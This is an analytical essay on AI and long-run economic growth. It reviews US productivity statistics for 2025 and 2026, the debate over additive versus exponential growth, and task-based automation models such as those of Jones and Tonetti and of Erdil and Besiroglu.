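Official figures understate productivity growth while firms are increasing intangible investment that the statistics leave out, and overstate it when firms begin to benefit from that investment. For example, measured productivity might fall by 5% and then rise by nearly 16% from that lower level, although the true gain is 10%. If the investment grows at the same pace as the rest of the economy, it has little effect on measured growth. After adjusting for intangible investment related to computers and software, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that the level of American total factor productivity (TFP)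 in 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official figures showed.

The J-curve makes a productivity shift harder to recognise because weak productivity may hide an acceleration that has already begun, and a strong rise may exaggerate one. *Uspeh umetne inteligence še ni uspeh gospodarstva*, an article in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, points out that a slow response proves neither that a technology has failed nor that a jump is coming. Economists would have to measure the hidden investment separately to use the J-curve as evidence of a future acceleration.

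### The American figures for 2025 and 2026

The latest American data are stronger than the 2010s average, but they have already changed several times. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' estimates of growth in output per hour outside farming have changed as follows.

| Period | Earlier estimate | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2025 | 3.3% | 4.1% |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 4.9% | 5.2% |
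| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 2.8% | 1.8% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 3.6% | none yet |
| Whole of 2024 | 3.0% | 3.2% |
| Whole of 2025 | 2.2% | 2.1%, then 2.3% |

Productivity figures have often surprised economists. Those polled by Reuters had expected growth of 3.0% in the third quarter of 2025, according to The Standard's *US third quarter productivity rises at fastest pace in two years*. For the fourth quarter, the forecast in CME Group's *US* summary of the release was 1.9%, compared with a first estimate of 2.8%. The Bureau later cut its estimate to 1.8%, as Used Car News' *Productivity Increased in Q4* reported, which put the forecast within 0.1 percentage points of the revised figure.

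US labour productivity rose 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to figures released on 5 November. Economists had expected 2.9% (Dow Jones Newswires, 2026, *US-Produktivität wächst im 3Q viel stärker als erwartet*). Over the year to that quarter, output per hour rose 2.1%. *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami*, in the Polish newspaper Parkiet, reports that the same release raised the estimates for 2024 and 2025. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) gives average growth of 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% from 2007 to 2019.

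In *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell*, Sandy Batten of the data company Haver Analytics sees a lasting pickup in productivity growth that began at the start of 2023. Batten puts growth from then until the third quarter of 2025 at 2.7% a year, well above trend. Haver Analytics' *Revised Productivity* also describes growth as generally firm since late 2022, but warns that quarterly figures swing widely.

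Economists also disagree about the cause. ColoradoBiz reported in January 2026 that economists credited AI investment and slow hiring. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, concludes that most of the pickup predates generative AI, whose effect on total productivity still looks small. The timing supports this conclusion, since ChatGPT came out only weeks before Batten's starting date and few firms could have reorganised around it by then. *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers* (Messer, 2026) repeats Solow's complaint for AI and expects no change until companies use it to build new things rather than to cut costs.

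The signs are stronger in the information sector. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that productivity there has grown much faster than usual since generative AI arrived. But the sector produces only about 5 or 6% of American GDP, so even if its productivity grew 10 percentage points faster than before, growth in the whole economy would rise by only a little over half a percentage point.

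Pay growth is not yet evidence of a lasting acceleration in productivity. After inflation, hourly pay rose by only 1.0% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, less than half as much as productivity. Labour's share of output fell to 53.0%, the lowest since the series began in 1947. In Kahn and Rich's model, this would count against a higher productivity trend. However, if automation shifts income from workers to the owners of capital, productivity growth could rise permanently without pay keeping up, and their method would be slow to detect it.

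Under Edge and colleagues' rule, the estimated trend changes slowly. Seven years of growth at 2.2% would raise it from 1.5% at the end of 2019 to about 1.9%. The gain for quarterly data is about 0.03, so one quarter of growth at 3.6% instead of 1.9% raises the estimate by only 0.05 percentage points.

With a threshold of two standard errors, confirming a rise in productivity growth takes (2 × noise ÷ rise)² years of data. The table applies this formula to two readings of the data, using the 1.5% growth rate from 2007 to 2019 as the old trend. Batten's 2.7% falls to about 2.5% once the slower year to the third quarter of 2026 is included. Edge and colleagues' data suggest yearly noise of about 1.5 points, but it could be lower in calm periods. The last column also allows for error in the old trend, which is estimated from only twelve noisy years.

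| New trend | Yearly noise | More quarters needed if the old trend is exactly 1.5% | More quarters needed if the old trend is uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2% since late 2019 | 1 point | 6 | 75 |
| 2.2% since late 2019 | 1.5 points | 47 | no number is enough |
| 2.5% since the start of 2023 | 1 point | 1 | 9 |
| 2.5% since the start of 2023 | 1.5 points | 21 | 129 |

In the second row, no amount of new data is enough, because new data cannot reduce the error in the old average. The last two rows are too optimistic, because nobody chose 2023 as the starting date in advance. Output per hour had fallen in 2022, so some of the growth that followed was probably a rebound.

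All these counts assume that growth continues at the same rate and that revisions do not materially change the data. A much larger acceleration would be easier to recognise. Even with noise of 1.5 points, a rise of 3 points would reach the threshold after about a year if the old trend were known. However, a strong recovery from a recession could look the same at first.

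## Steady growth since 1950 and what it can prove

American income per person has grown by about 2% a year since around 1870. Charles Jones (2023), in *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth*, plots it on a logarithmic scale and finds that one straight line fits all 150 years surprisingly well. Income fell below the line during the Depression and recovered in the 1940s, but neither change altered the slope for long. Anyone who expects automation to speed up growth therefore has to explain why so many earlier inventions did not.

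### Great inventions and the 2% line

Since the 1870s, Americans have adopted electric power, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes a passage in which Charles Jones writes that apparently none of these technologies changed the country's long-run growth rate. Some of them also automated parts of research, as many people expect AI to do.

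Computing is the most striking case. A desktop computer today is roughly 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of the early 1970s. The blog post asks whether someone who had known this in 1970 would have predicted that growth would stay near 2%. Most people would probably have guessed much higher. If so, a forecaster who knew nothing about technology and extended the trend would have done better than one who knew how powerful computers would become.

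An invention can keep growth from slowing without raising it. Charles Jones suggests that growth may have stayed at 2% only because a major new technology arrived every few decades. We can't tell from the growth record whether he is right, because we can't observe how the American economy would have grown without technologies such as electricity.

### Where growth was not steady

A straight line through 150 years also hides smaller changes. If growth fell from 2% to 1% for fifteen years, income would end up 14% below the old trend, but that gap would take up only about a twentieth of the height of Charles Jones's chart.

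Other figures do show a slowdown. *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine?* (2025), by the Washington think tank ITIF, puts growth in American output per hour at 2.3% a year from 1947 to 2007 and 1.6% since. In Charles Jones's figures, TFP growth in private business fell from 1.1% a year before 2003 to 0.6% afterwards. In manufacturing, where output is easiest to measure, it fell from 1.6% to 0.4%. *A Bayesian model comparison for trend-cycle decompositions of output* compares several ways of separating the trend in American GDP from the business cycle. The best one has a break in 2007, when trend growth fell from about 3.4% to 1.5% a year. Slower growth in the workforce may explain part of that fall, because the figures are for total GDP.

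Other rich countries grew much less steadily. In the estimates of the economic historian Angus Maddison, income per person between 1950 and 1973 grew by about 4% a year in Western Europe and 8% in Japan. Over the next 25 years both slowed to around 2%, as the gains from rebuilding after the war and catching up with American technology shrank. World output grew by nearly 5% a year before 1973, by about 3% in the following quarter-century and, helped by China, by 3.7% between 2000 and 2019. The 2% line is therefore mainly a fact about the United States. The US record is the right one for asking whether inventions change growth at the technological frontier, though it covers only one country.

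### Constant percentages or constant amounts

Even for the United States, a constant percentage may be the wrong description. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, argue that TFP rises by a constant amount each year. (Their Jones is Callum Jones of the Federal Reserve Board.) They compare two models, in which A is TFP, t is the year and τ is the number of years ahead:

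- exponential: ln A(t + τ) = ln A(t) + g × τ + noise
- additive: A(t + τ) = A(t) + b × τ + noise

In the exponential model, the expected gain is proportional to the level already reached, while in the additive model it is a constant amount b. Additive growth corresponds to B = −1 in g = s × y^B, the equation that researchers fit to long-run world output, because with a constant gain the percentage growth rate g halves when the level y doubles.

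According to Jones and colleagues, a yearly gain of 2.5% of the 1947 level describes American TFP since the war well.

| Year | TFP with constant gains | Growth rate with constant gains | TFP if growth had stayed at 2.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 1.00 | 2.5% | 1.00 |
| 1967 | 1.50 | 1.7% | 1.64 |
| 1987 | 2.00 | 1.25% | 2.69 |
| 2007 | 2.50 | 1.0% | 4.40 |

In the additive model, the growth rate falls by more than half even though nothing has gone wrong. On this view, the productivity slowdown has puzzled economists because they expected growth to be exponential. When Jones and colleagues fitted both models to data from 1947–1983, the exponential model forecast far too much TFP for 1984–2019, while the additive model's forecast was close.

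Output per hour grows faster than TFP because a more productive economy also accumulates more capital per worker. If capital earns a third of income and its return stays constant, output per hour is proportional to TFP to the power of 1.5. The constant gains in the table then imply that output per hour grew by an average of 2.3% a year from 1947 to 2007 and by 1.4% from 2007 to 2025. ITIF's figures are 2.3% and 1.6%. Jones and colleagues chose the 2.5% knowing the whole post-war record, so the close match is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be.

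### The test on data since 1890

The formal test uses American TFP from 1890 to 2022, excluding the war years 1942–46. Jones and colleagues let b and g drift slowly from year to year. They estimated both from the data up to each year and calculated a probability for every possible level of TFP ten years later. Each model's score was the logarithm of the probability it gave to the level TFP actually reached. They added up each model's scores over time and used the difference between the totals to update the probability that each model was the better one.

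They gave the exponential model a prior probability of 90%. They also counted only a quarter of the difference in scores, because the usual formula leads to near-certainty too quickly. Under that formula, a lead of 3 would multiply the odds by 20, though noise can easily produce a lead that large. With the lower weight, the additive model needs a lead of 8.8 instead of 2.2 to become as probable as the exponential one.

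The probability of the additive model was near 10% until about the 1970s. It then rose to almost 100% and stayed there except for a short dip in the 2000s. With TFP in 1890 set to 1, the typical error of a ten-year forecast was 0.26 for the additive model and 0.40 for the exponential model.

It took some eighty years before the data clearly favoured one model, mostly because the trend changed in the 1930s. In principle, a forecaster who knew the starting trend exactly should be able to tell exponential from additive growth much sooner. With growth of 2% a year and noise of 1%, TFP would rise from 1 to 1.22 in ten years under exponential growth and to 1.20 under additive growth, a gap of about twice the noise.

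Neither model could forecast that change. The estimated yearly gain was about 0.02 until the 1930s and about 0.07 by 1950, and both models' forecasts for the 1950s were much too low. A forecast made in 1930 by extending gains of 0.02 would have had TFP rising by 0.4 over twenty years, whereas gains of 0.07 would have raised it by 1.4. Robert Solow noticed a break at about 1930 in his data for 1909–1949, but he did not publish this until 1957. The additive model is therefore better at predicting growth within an era, but no better at predicting when the era will end.

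Falling volatility might have falsely favoured the additive model. American growth became less volatile over the period, and the additive model already allows for this, because a shock of the same absolute size is a smaller percentage of a higher level. Jones and colleagues therefore repeated the test with noise that could change in size, and the additive model still performed better. It also did so when they allowed each model two sudden breaks in its trend. They accept that a curve bending slightly upwards might fit as well as a straight line, but their evidence rules out the strong curvature of exponential growth.

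### Other countries and other forecasters

The same team applied both models to 23 countries from 1950 to 2022. In their table of errors, the additive model forecasts better for every country except Greece, and the exponential model's errors are nearly 80% larger in the median country. The paper's text instead gives Ireland as the exception and 30% to 60% as the difference. That range may be how much smaller the additive model's errors are, which would fit most of the table. Korea and Taiwan also show roughly constant gains, even during their "miracle" decades. China's pattern is unclear because its growth changed so abruptly around 1980.

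The 23 countries provide less independent support for the additive model than their number suggests, because most of them were catching up with the United States. Their percentage growth would have fallen even if the frontier had been growing exponentially. A version of the paper that Jones and colleagues released later in 2026 more cautiously calls American growth "conditionally additive" and describes the international data only as consistent with the additive model.

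In *Do Mature Economies Grow Exponentially?*, Lange, Pütz and Kopp (2016) had already tested whether income per person grew exponentially in 18 rich countries between 1960 and 2013, and found reason to doubt it.

Jones and colleagues then asked which model professional forecasters seem to use. They converted forecasts of output per hour from the Survey of Professional Forecasters and the Council of Economic Advisers into forecasts of TFP. The survey's ten-year forecasts fit the additive model with a probability close to one. The Council's forecasts do too, except those from 2017–2021, which were unusually optimistic. The additive model also predicted TFP more accurately than either group did, especially between 2010 and 2020.

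The match does not show that forecasters expect TFP to rise by a constant amount each year. Survey respondents give only a single average growth rate for the next ten years. Growth of 1% a year would take TFP from 100 to 110.5, while gains of 1 point a year would take it to 110, and that difference is too small to reveal which path they expect. Forecasters who believe in a constant percentage but keep lowering it when growth falls short, as in Edge and colleagues' learning rule, would make much the same forecasts.

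### More and more researchers

Economists who study where ideas come from have an explanation for why growth has not risen. It starts from an equation that Charles Jones proposed in 1995:

yearly gain in A = A^φ × number of researchers

φ measures how much existing technology helps people find more. If φ is 1, a constant number of researchers produces constant percentage growth, and doubling that number would double the growth rate. If φ is 0, a constant number of researchers adds the same amount to A each year, so the number of researchers must double each time A doubles to keep percentage growth constant.

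Computer chips show how much more research steady growth can require. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years between the 1970s and the 2010s, which is growth of 35% a year. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and two co-authors found that by the 2010s each doubling took 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. That increase would not appear in a chart of chip density, which grew steadily.

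The whole economy followed a similar pattern. American investment in research, software and other intellectual property rose from about 1% of GDP in the 1930s to more than 6% in recent years. Jones divides the 2% annual growth since the 1950s roughly as follows.

| Source of growth in US income per person | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| A rising share of effort going into research | 0.7 |
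| More schooling | 0.5 |
| Better use of people's talents | 0.3 |
| A growing population, and so more researchers | 0.3 |
| A larger share of people in work | 0.2 |

Population growth is the only source of economic growth that could continue indefinitely, and it is now slowing in most of the world. The share of people in research can't rise above 100%, and schooling has nearly stopped rising. When the other sources run out, growth could fall to about 0.3% a year. Charles Jones warns that the size of each source's contribution is uncertain. But if the estimates are even roughly right, steady growth came from several temporary forces that happened to add up to about 2% a year.

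The explanation is hard to reconcile with additive growth. Jones and colleagues suggest that φ is close to 0 for the economy as a whole. If φ were 0, the growing number of researchers should have produced larger gains every year, but in their data the gains have been roughly constant since the 1930s. Either φ is below 0, so that each advance makes the next one harder, or research spending is a poor measure of the effort put into new ideas. They are cautious about this measure because formal research is only part of innovation and few records of it exist from before the Second World War.

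Forecasts depend heavily on whether growth has stayed near 2% by coincidence or because something pulls it back. Pietro Peretto has proposed a model in which growth is pulled back. When research becomes more profitable, new firms enter and divide the research effort among more products, which stops growth from speeding up. If the model is right, even a very large boost to research might leave growth near 2%. Tom Davidson, in his report for Open Philanthropy, objects that the number of firms would then have to grow faster than the population, whereas many markets have become more concentrated. He thinks it about 75% likely that growth has been steady because a growing number of researchers has offset the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. In that case, growth would change if the number of researchers began to grow much faster or much more slowly.

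### Is a century of steady growth long enough?

Davidson weighs the steady 2% growth at the frontier against the long rise in the growth rate of world output. He gives more weight to the recent trend for the near future, because it rests on better data, and more to the long-run trend for distant dates. He argues that even someone who trusts no theory of growth should not rule out another increase, because the growth rate has risen before and 120 steady years are too few to show that it never will again.

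*Comments on "Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?"*, Benjamin Jones's review of Davidson's report, accepts that growth must once have been much slower, since people need a minimum income to survive. This can be shown without good data on ancient output. American income per person in 1870 was roughly $4,000 in today's money. If it had already been growing by 2% a year for two centuries, it would have been about $76 in 1670, too little for anyone to survive on.

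Davidson and Benjamin Jones disagree about how large a future increase in growth is plausible, given past increases. Davidson points out that growth in world output rose from 0.03% to 0.3% a year and then to 3%, so another tenfold rise would bring it to 30%. Jones replies that the ratio depends on a very uncertain starting point. Growth has risen a hundredfold if it started at 0.03%, but the ratio is infinite if it started at zero. The rise of about 3 percentage points is well established, but a rise of 27 points would be new. At 30% growth a year, people would be about 700 times richer after 25 years.

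Davidson concedes that the ratio is sensitive to the starting point. He answers with an imaginary economist in 1600 who knows that growth has risen by at most 0.3 percentage points and concludes that 3% growth is absurd. That economist would have been wrong, but 1600 is a convenient choice because a great acceleration followed. An economist who used the tenfold argument in 1900 would have seen no such increase in the next 120 years. The example is a reason to keep an open mind about a further acceleration, but not to expect one in any particular century.

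### A waiting-time calculation

A simple calculation gives a rough idea of how much a long steady period should count. Suppose that lasting changes in the growth rate arrive at random, at a rate of λ a year that never changes but that nobody knows. The chance of seeing none in t years is then e^(−λt). If every value of λ seemed equally plausible beforehand, the chance of none in the next s years, after t years without one, is

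t ÷ (t + s)

The steady period from 1950 to 2026 is 76 years long. The chance of at least one change in the next 25 years is therefore 25 ÷ (76 + 25), or 25%. If the steady period is instead 150 years long, the chance falls to 14%.

These percentages depend heavily on the starting assumption that every rate is equally plausible. They roughly halve under a common alternative, which makes low rates more plausible by weighting each rate λ by 1 ÷ √λ. The first assumption means expecting very frequent changes before looking at any data, so after a single quiet year the formula still gives a 96% chance of a change in the next 25.

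What counts as a change also matters. If k changes have occurred in t years, and every rate of occurrence seemed equally plausible at the start, the chance of no change in the next s years is (t ÷ (t + s))^(k+1).

| Record | Starting assumption about the rate | Chance of a change in the next 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| None in 76 years | all rates equally plausible | 25% |
| None in 76 years | low rates more plausible | 13% |
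| None in 150 years | all rates equally plausible | 14% |
| None in 150 years | low rates more plausible | 7% |
| Two since 1650 (1830 and 1930) | all rates equally plausible | 18% |
| Two since 1950 (the slowdowns of 1973 and 2007) | all rates equally plausible | 57% |
| Two in 12,000 years (farming and industry) | all rates equally plausible | 0.6% |

The dates 1830 and 1930 come from the additive account. Thomas Philippon's *Additive Growth* (2022) dates changes in the size of TFP gains to the late 1600s, the early 1800s and around 1930. Charles Jones sees no lasting change in American growth since 1870, which can be consistent with the large change Philippon sees around 1930. A jump in yearly gains followed by a slow fall in the percentage rate averages out to close to a steady 2%.

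The same disagreement affects what can be inferred from past great inventions. Electricity, the internal combustion engine, semiconductors and the internet can be treated as four trials, where success means changing the growth rate and every probability of success is assumed to be equally plausible beforehand. If none of the four succeeded, the next great invention has a one in six chance of success. Jones and colleagues link the shift of the 1930s to the large-scale use of several new technologies. If electricity caused that shift, it counts as one success and the chance rises to one in three.

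These calculations use no information about AI. They also assume that the chance of a change is the same every year, which would be wrong if the present is unusual. The most recent years may not belong to the quiet period, since a moderate change can take 15 years or more to detect. Counting only the first 60 years since 1950 as known to be quiet raises the estimate from 25% to 29%.

The results give the chance of a change of any size, in either direction. To get the chance of explosive growth, a forecaster would have to multiply them by the share of changes that are increases large enough to count. If that share were one in ten, the 25% would become 2.5%. The record since 1870 contains no such increase from which to estimate the share.

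## Models of how automation changes the growth rate

Machines have been taking over work from Americans for 150 years, and income per person has kept growing at about 2% a year. Economists can explain this with models in which production consists of many tasks and machines gradually take them over. The same models show what could make the growth rate change, though the results range from a slow rise over a century to unlimited output within decades.

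### Tasks and weak links

Suppose production requires many tasks, and either people or machines can do each one. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If σ is below one, total output stays limited however plentiful most tasks become, because production cannot do without the scarce ones, which economists call weak links. Conversable Economist gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 because cold weather had made its rubber seals brittle, a failure that better engines would not have prevented.

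If all tasks are equally important, total output Y depends on the output of each task, Yᵢ, as follows:

Y = [average of Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

With σ at 0.5, this becomes much simpler:

Y = 1 ÷ (average of 1 ÷ Yᵢ)

If the output of every task starts at 1, total output is also 1. If machines then do half the tasks in unlimited amounts, 1 ÷ Yᵢ is zero for those tasks, so the average falls to one half and total output doubles. If machines do 90% of the tasks, the average falls to 0.1 and total output rises tenfold.

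The analysis so far assumes that workers do nothing else after machines take over their tasks. If they move to the remaining tasks and are equally good at them, the gains are much larger. When machines do half the tasks, each remaining task gets twice as many workers, so total output quadruples instead of doubling. When machines do 90% of the tasks, each remaining task gets ten times as many workers, and output rises a hundredfold.

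| Share of tasks that machines do | Output if workers stay put | Output if workers move |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 25% | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 50% | 2 | 4 |
| 75% | 4 | 16 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 |
| 100% | no limit | no limit |

Most of the gain in output comes late in the process of automation. If workers move to the tasks that remain, raising the share of tasks automated from 90% to 99% multiplies output by a hundred, as much as automating the first 90% did.

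### How automation can leave growth steady

If workers move to the tasks that machines don't yet do, growth from automation equals x ÷ (1 − σ), where x is the share of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. With σ at 0.5 and x at 1%, output grows by 2% a year. Machines do half the tasks after about 70 years and 90% after about 230. Growth stays at 2% throughout because machines take over fewer tasks each year, but automating each one raises output by a larger percentage.

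If machines instead took over 1% of the original tasks every year, growth would start at 2%, reach 4% when half the tasks were left and 20% when a tenth were left. Steady growth therefore requires machines to take over fewer tasks each year. Growth stops being steady if x rises, if machines become able to do every task, or if they reach tasks they can never do. In the last case, growth slows to the rate at which people get better at those tasks.

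Real machines are limited, and their owners receive over a third of income. Benjamin Jones, who reviewed Davidson's report, and Xiaojie Liu showed in a 2024 article in the American Economic Review how that share could stay constant while automation continues. Capital's share of income rises when machines take over new tasks. It falls when machines improve at tasks they already do, because prices drop faster than quantities rise. With σ at 0.5, if the output of a task doubles relative to total output, its relative price falls to a quarter, so its share of total spending halves. If the two effects balance, growth and income shares can both stay steady with automation far from complete.

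### Computing's share of income

Computers illustrate the second effect. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Charles Jones and Tonetti (2026) found that the share of American business income that pays for computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0%, even as computers became far more powerful. Computing power became so cheap that total spending on it shrank relative to the economy.

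They see this as evidence that σ is below one. I think it is good evidence about the tasks computers already do, but it does not show that a more general technology would follow the same pattern. The rise in the 1990s suggests that the share can grow when computers spread to new tasks quickly enough. The figures also seem to cover equipment but not software, and they come from a December 2024 release, which is too early to show much about AI.

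Income shares also give a quick estimate of what unlimited AI could add to output. If AI did tasks that account for a share s of income in unlimited amounts, and nothing else changed, output would be multiplied by

(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

| Tasks with unlimited output | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 2% of income | 0.5% | 0.9% | 2% | 6% |
| All cognitive work, taken as a third of income | 11% | 19% | 50% | 238% |
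| Half of all inputs | 19% | 35% | 100% | 700% |

Jones and Tonetti set σ to 0.3, the average in a survey of estimates of how easily capital replaces labour. A few other studies find 0.4 to 0.7, but their estimates include the effect of switching tasks from people to machines, so σ should be lower than they suggest.

Even unlimited cognitive work would then raise output by only about a fifth. Spread over twenty years, this increase would add 0.9 percentage points a year to growth. Growth would then return to its old rate. But this calculation again assumes the replaced workers stay idle. If they were half the workforce and could all do the remaining human work equally well, the gain would be 48%.

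### How much past growth came from automation

Jones and Tonetti also used the task model to divide up American productivity growth since 1950. In the model, a firm switches from a worker to a machine when the two cost the same, so it saves money only later, as the machine becomes cheaper relative to the worker. If both cost $100 at the switch and the machine's cost then falls by 3.6% a year relative to the worker's, after twenty years the machine costs $48 for every $100 the worker would cost.

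Their main equation is

TFP growth = growth from people and other sources + capital's share × (improvement in machines − improvement in people)

For American private business from 1950 to 2023, the figures are roughly

1.2% = −0.1% + 0.35 × 3.6%

The first term is the growth rate of a measure of labour's productivity, 2.3% a year, minus the effect of concentrating workers on fewer tasks. The low result is more plausible because the data already exclude the effects of better education. Jones and Tonetti ask whether a graduate today, without a computer, could write essays or invert matrices much better than one in 1950.

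They then ask what would have happened if machines had kept improving but had taken over no new tasks after 1950. Capital's share of income would have fallen from about a third to almost nothing by 2023, instead of rising to 42%. Better machines would have mattered less and less, and TFP growth would have been 87% lower. Freezing automation in 1987 would have removed 57% of subsequent growth in carmaking and 20% in the computer industry.

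The weakest part of this calculation is the number of tasks that machines had taken over, since no statistical agency counts them. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list tasks that were essential both in 1950 and now, and to estimate how far machines had taken over each one at different dates. For private business, the average rose from 33% in 1950 to 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. Machines therefore took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

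If the true rate was half that, the share in 2023 would be about 64%. A chatbot or a team of historians could easily make an error of that size. Halving the rate would cut the improvement of machines relative to people from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The method could then confidently attribute at most about 4% of growth since 1950 to automation, instead of 87%. Jones and Tonetti report the drop to 0.1 but leave the frozen-automation result blank for that case. They plan to repeat the queries many times to estimate the margin of error, which would help but could not detect a bias present in every answer.

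Benjamin Jones and Liu instead inferred the extent of automation from economic data, assuming that workers do not get better at tasks. They found that in manufacturing, machines have improved little at the average task since 1960. Jones and Tonetti also used a task model, but the two results suggest different sources of past growth.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as automation. Balsinde's *Past Automation and Future*, a summary of a February 2026 talk by Jones and Tonetti, attributes about half of past growth to automation. In the March draft, automation's share is zero if the term covers only the switch to a machine, and 87% if it also covers the machine's later improvement.

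### Two simulations of the future

Jones and Tonetti add research to the model to simulate the future. New ideas improve machines a lot and people slightly. Better machines take over more tasks, which raises output, and a fixed share of output pays for more research. In the first simulation, machines improve relative to people at the pace measured for private business since 1950. In the second, the whole economy automates as the computer industry did, with machines improving 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people.

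| March 2026 draft | Past pattern continues | Whole economy like computing |
|---|---|---|
| Growth at the start, 2020 | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Growth later | 2.5% by 2075 | over 6% by 2030, 9.6% by 2040 |
| Income per person | 13% above the old trend in 2060 | no limit shortly before 2060 |

The strength of the feedback is easiest to see in a number they call Φ. If total output rises by 1%, the extra research eventually raises output per person by Φ%. When Φ is below one, each round of feedback is smaller than the last, and growth settles at

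long-run growth = Φ × population growth ÷ (1 − Φ)

When Φ is above one, each round is larger than the last and output reaches infinity in finite time. Φ is 0.95 in the first simulation and 2.06 in the second.

If population grows by 1% a year, long-run growth is 19% a year when Φ is 0.95, 9% when it is 0.90 and 4% when it is 0.80. Nobody can measure Φ precisely enough to choose between these values. The first simulation is much more informative about the next few decades, when growth rises slowly, than about the long-run growth rate.

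The results of both simulations also depend on whether some tasks will always need people. If machines eventually do everything, growth becomes explosive. If people must always do 3% of tasks, growth rises for a while and then falls towards 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve. In a third, intermediate case, the share of human tasks shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. In the first simulation, the paths of income in these three cases are indistinguishable for 75 years.

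The second simulation's timing has already proved wrong, because American output per hour has grown by only about 2.2% a year since the end of 2019. Jones and Tonetti present the simulation as an extreme case, and the fast phase could still start later. But they count from 2020 to get their date of about 2060 for unlimited income, so that date would have to move later too.

The simulation results have also changed between versions. In their January draft, Jones and Tonetti put income in the first simulation at 19% above trend by 2060 and called their use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results. In May, Charles Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) put the gain at 15% and raised the second simulation's growth rate for 2040 from 9.6% to 13.0%.

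### Machines as extra workers

In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu argue that AI automation could make growth much faster. They start from an ordinary production function, in which doubling both capital and labour doubles output. An economy can turn its output into more capital but not into more people. With labour fixed and capital's exponent at 0.35, doubling capital raises output by only 27%.

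If machines can replace workers, investment can expand both capital and the effective workforce, and better ideas then raise output further. This restores the feedback in Kremer's account of early history, in which larger populations produced more ideas and better technology supported larger populations. That feedback stopped when richer parents began to have smaller families, but owners of machines would have a strong incentive to keep building more.

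Replacing all workers would not by itself make growth explosive. Suppose machines do all the work, capital is worth 2.5 years of output, investment is 20% of output, and 5% of capital wears out each year. Growth is then 0.20 ÷ 2.5 − 0.05 = 3% a year. If machines also become 4.1% more productive each year, growth rises to 11% after about 17 years and 27% after 34.

Growth is much faster if the new machines are cheap. If capital is worth only half a year of output, the same equation gives growth of 35% a year immediately. An AI system that cost $25,000 and did work worth $50,000 a year would meet that condition, if enough such work existed and the system needed little other equipment. How soon growth becomes explosive therefore depends on what the machines cost as well as what they can do.

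Erdil and Besiroglu consider nine objections to the idea that AI could cause explosive growth, including regulation, physical bottlenecks and slow automation, and think most are unlikely to be decisive. They conclude that such growth is plausible if AI can replace human labour broadly, but that nobody should be highly confident of it.

### Criticisms of the weak-link forecasts

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) thinks Jones and Tonetti's model is a reasonable way to measure past automation but contains nothing specific to AI. He criticizes the January draft, but most of his criticisms also apply to the March draft.

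In Jones and Tonetti's model, new ideas improve machines everywhere by a fixed pattern, whereas inventors would concentrate on whatever was holding production back. Past automation rates already reflect some of this effort, since firms have always wanted to replace expensive workers. But if people did only a few tasks and those tasks took most of the economy's spending, the incentive to automate them would be far stronger than anything in the data. Jones and Tonetti acknowledge in their historical analysis that research effort probably shifts in this way, but they leave this shift out of the simulations.

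Coey also doubts that the difficulty of finding ideas will stay constant. The model uses an idea equation like the one Charles Jones proposed in 1995, with an exponent of −2 on existing ideas, so each discovery makes the next one much harder. If AI made research easier and raised the exponent to −1.5, Φ in the first simulation would rise from 0.95 to 1.14, enough to make growth explosive in the mathematical sense. But with growth starting at 2%, output would take about 350 years to become infinite under the simple formula for hyperbolic growth, so the change would hardly affect the model's results for this century.

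He also suggests adding digital workers, whose numbers could grow faster than the human workforce. The model already partly includes them, because an AI system that does a person's task counts as capital. But it has no separate stock of AI that can grow faster than buildings and trucks and improve itself without waiting for the whole economy to fund more research. If AI progress comes mainly from AI doing AI research, this seems to me the most serious omission.

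The March draft appeared 18 days after Coey's post. Its second simulation speeds up automation but keeps the same structure. This partly answers Coey's complaint that past data may be a poor guide to AI, though the draft does not present the simulation as a reply.

Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) is a blog post on a newer version of the model with σ at 0.2. It accepts that weak links will remain but argues that few of them will be human labour after about 2030. The author expects general-purpose robots around the end of the decade and growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, partly because the length of the tasks that AI can complete has been rising quickly. The post also notes that Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023.

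He is right that output can grow much faster when the scarce input is something the economy can build, such as power stations. But he goes too far in claiming that σ then stops mattering, since a shortage of electricity would limit output just as a shortage of workers does. His dates also assume that progress in cognitive tasks will carry over to physical ones, for which he has less evidence.

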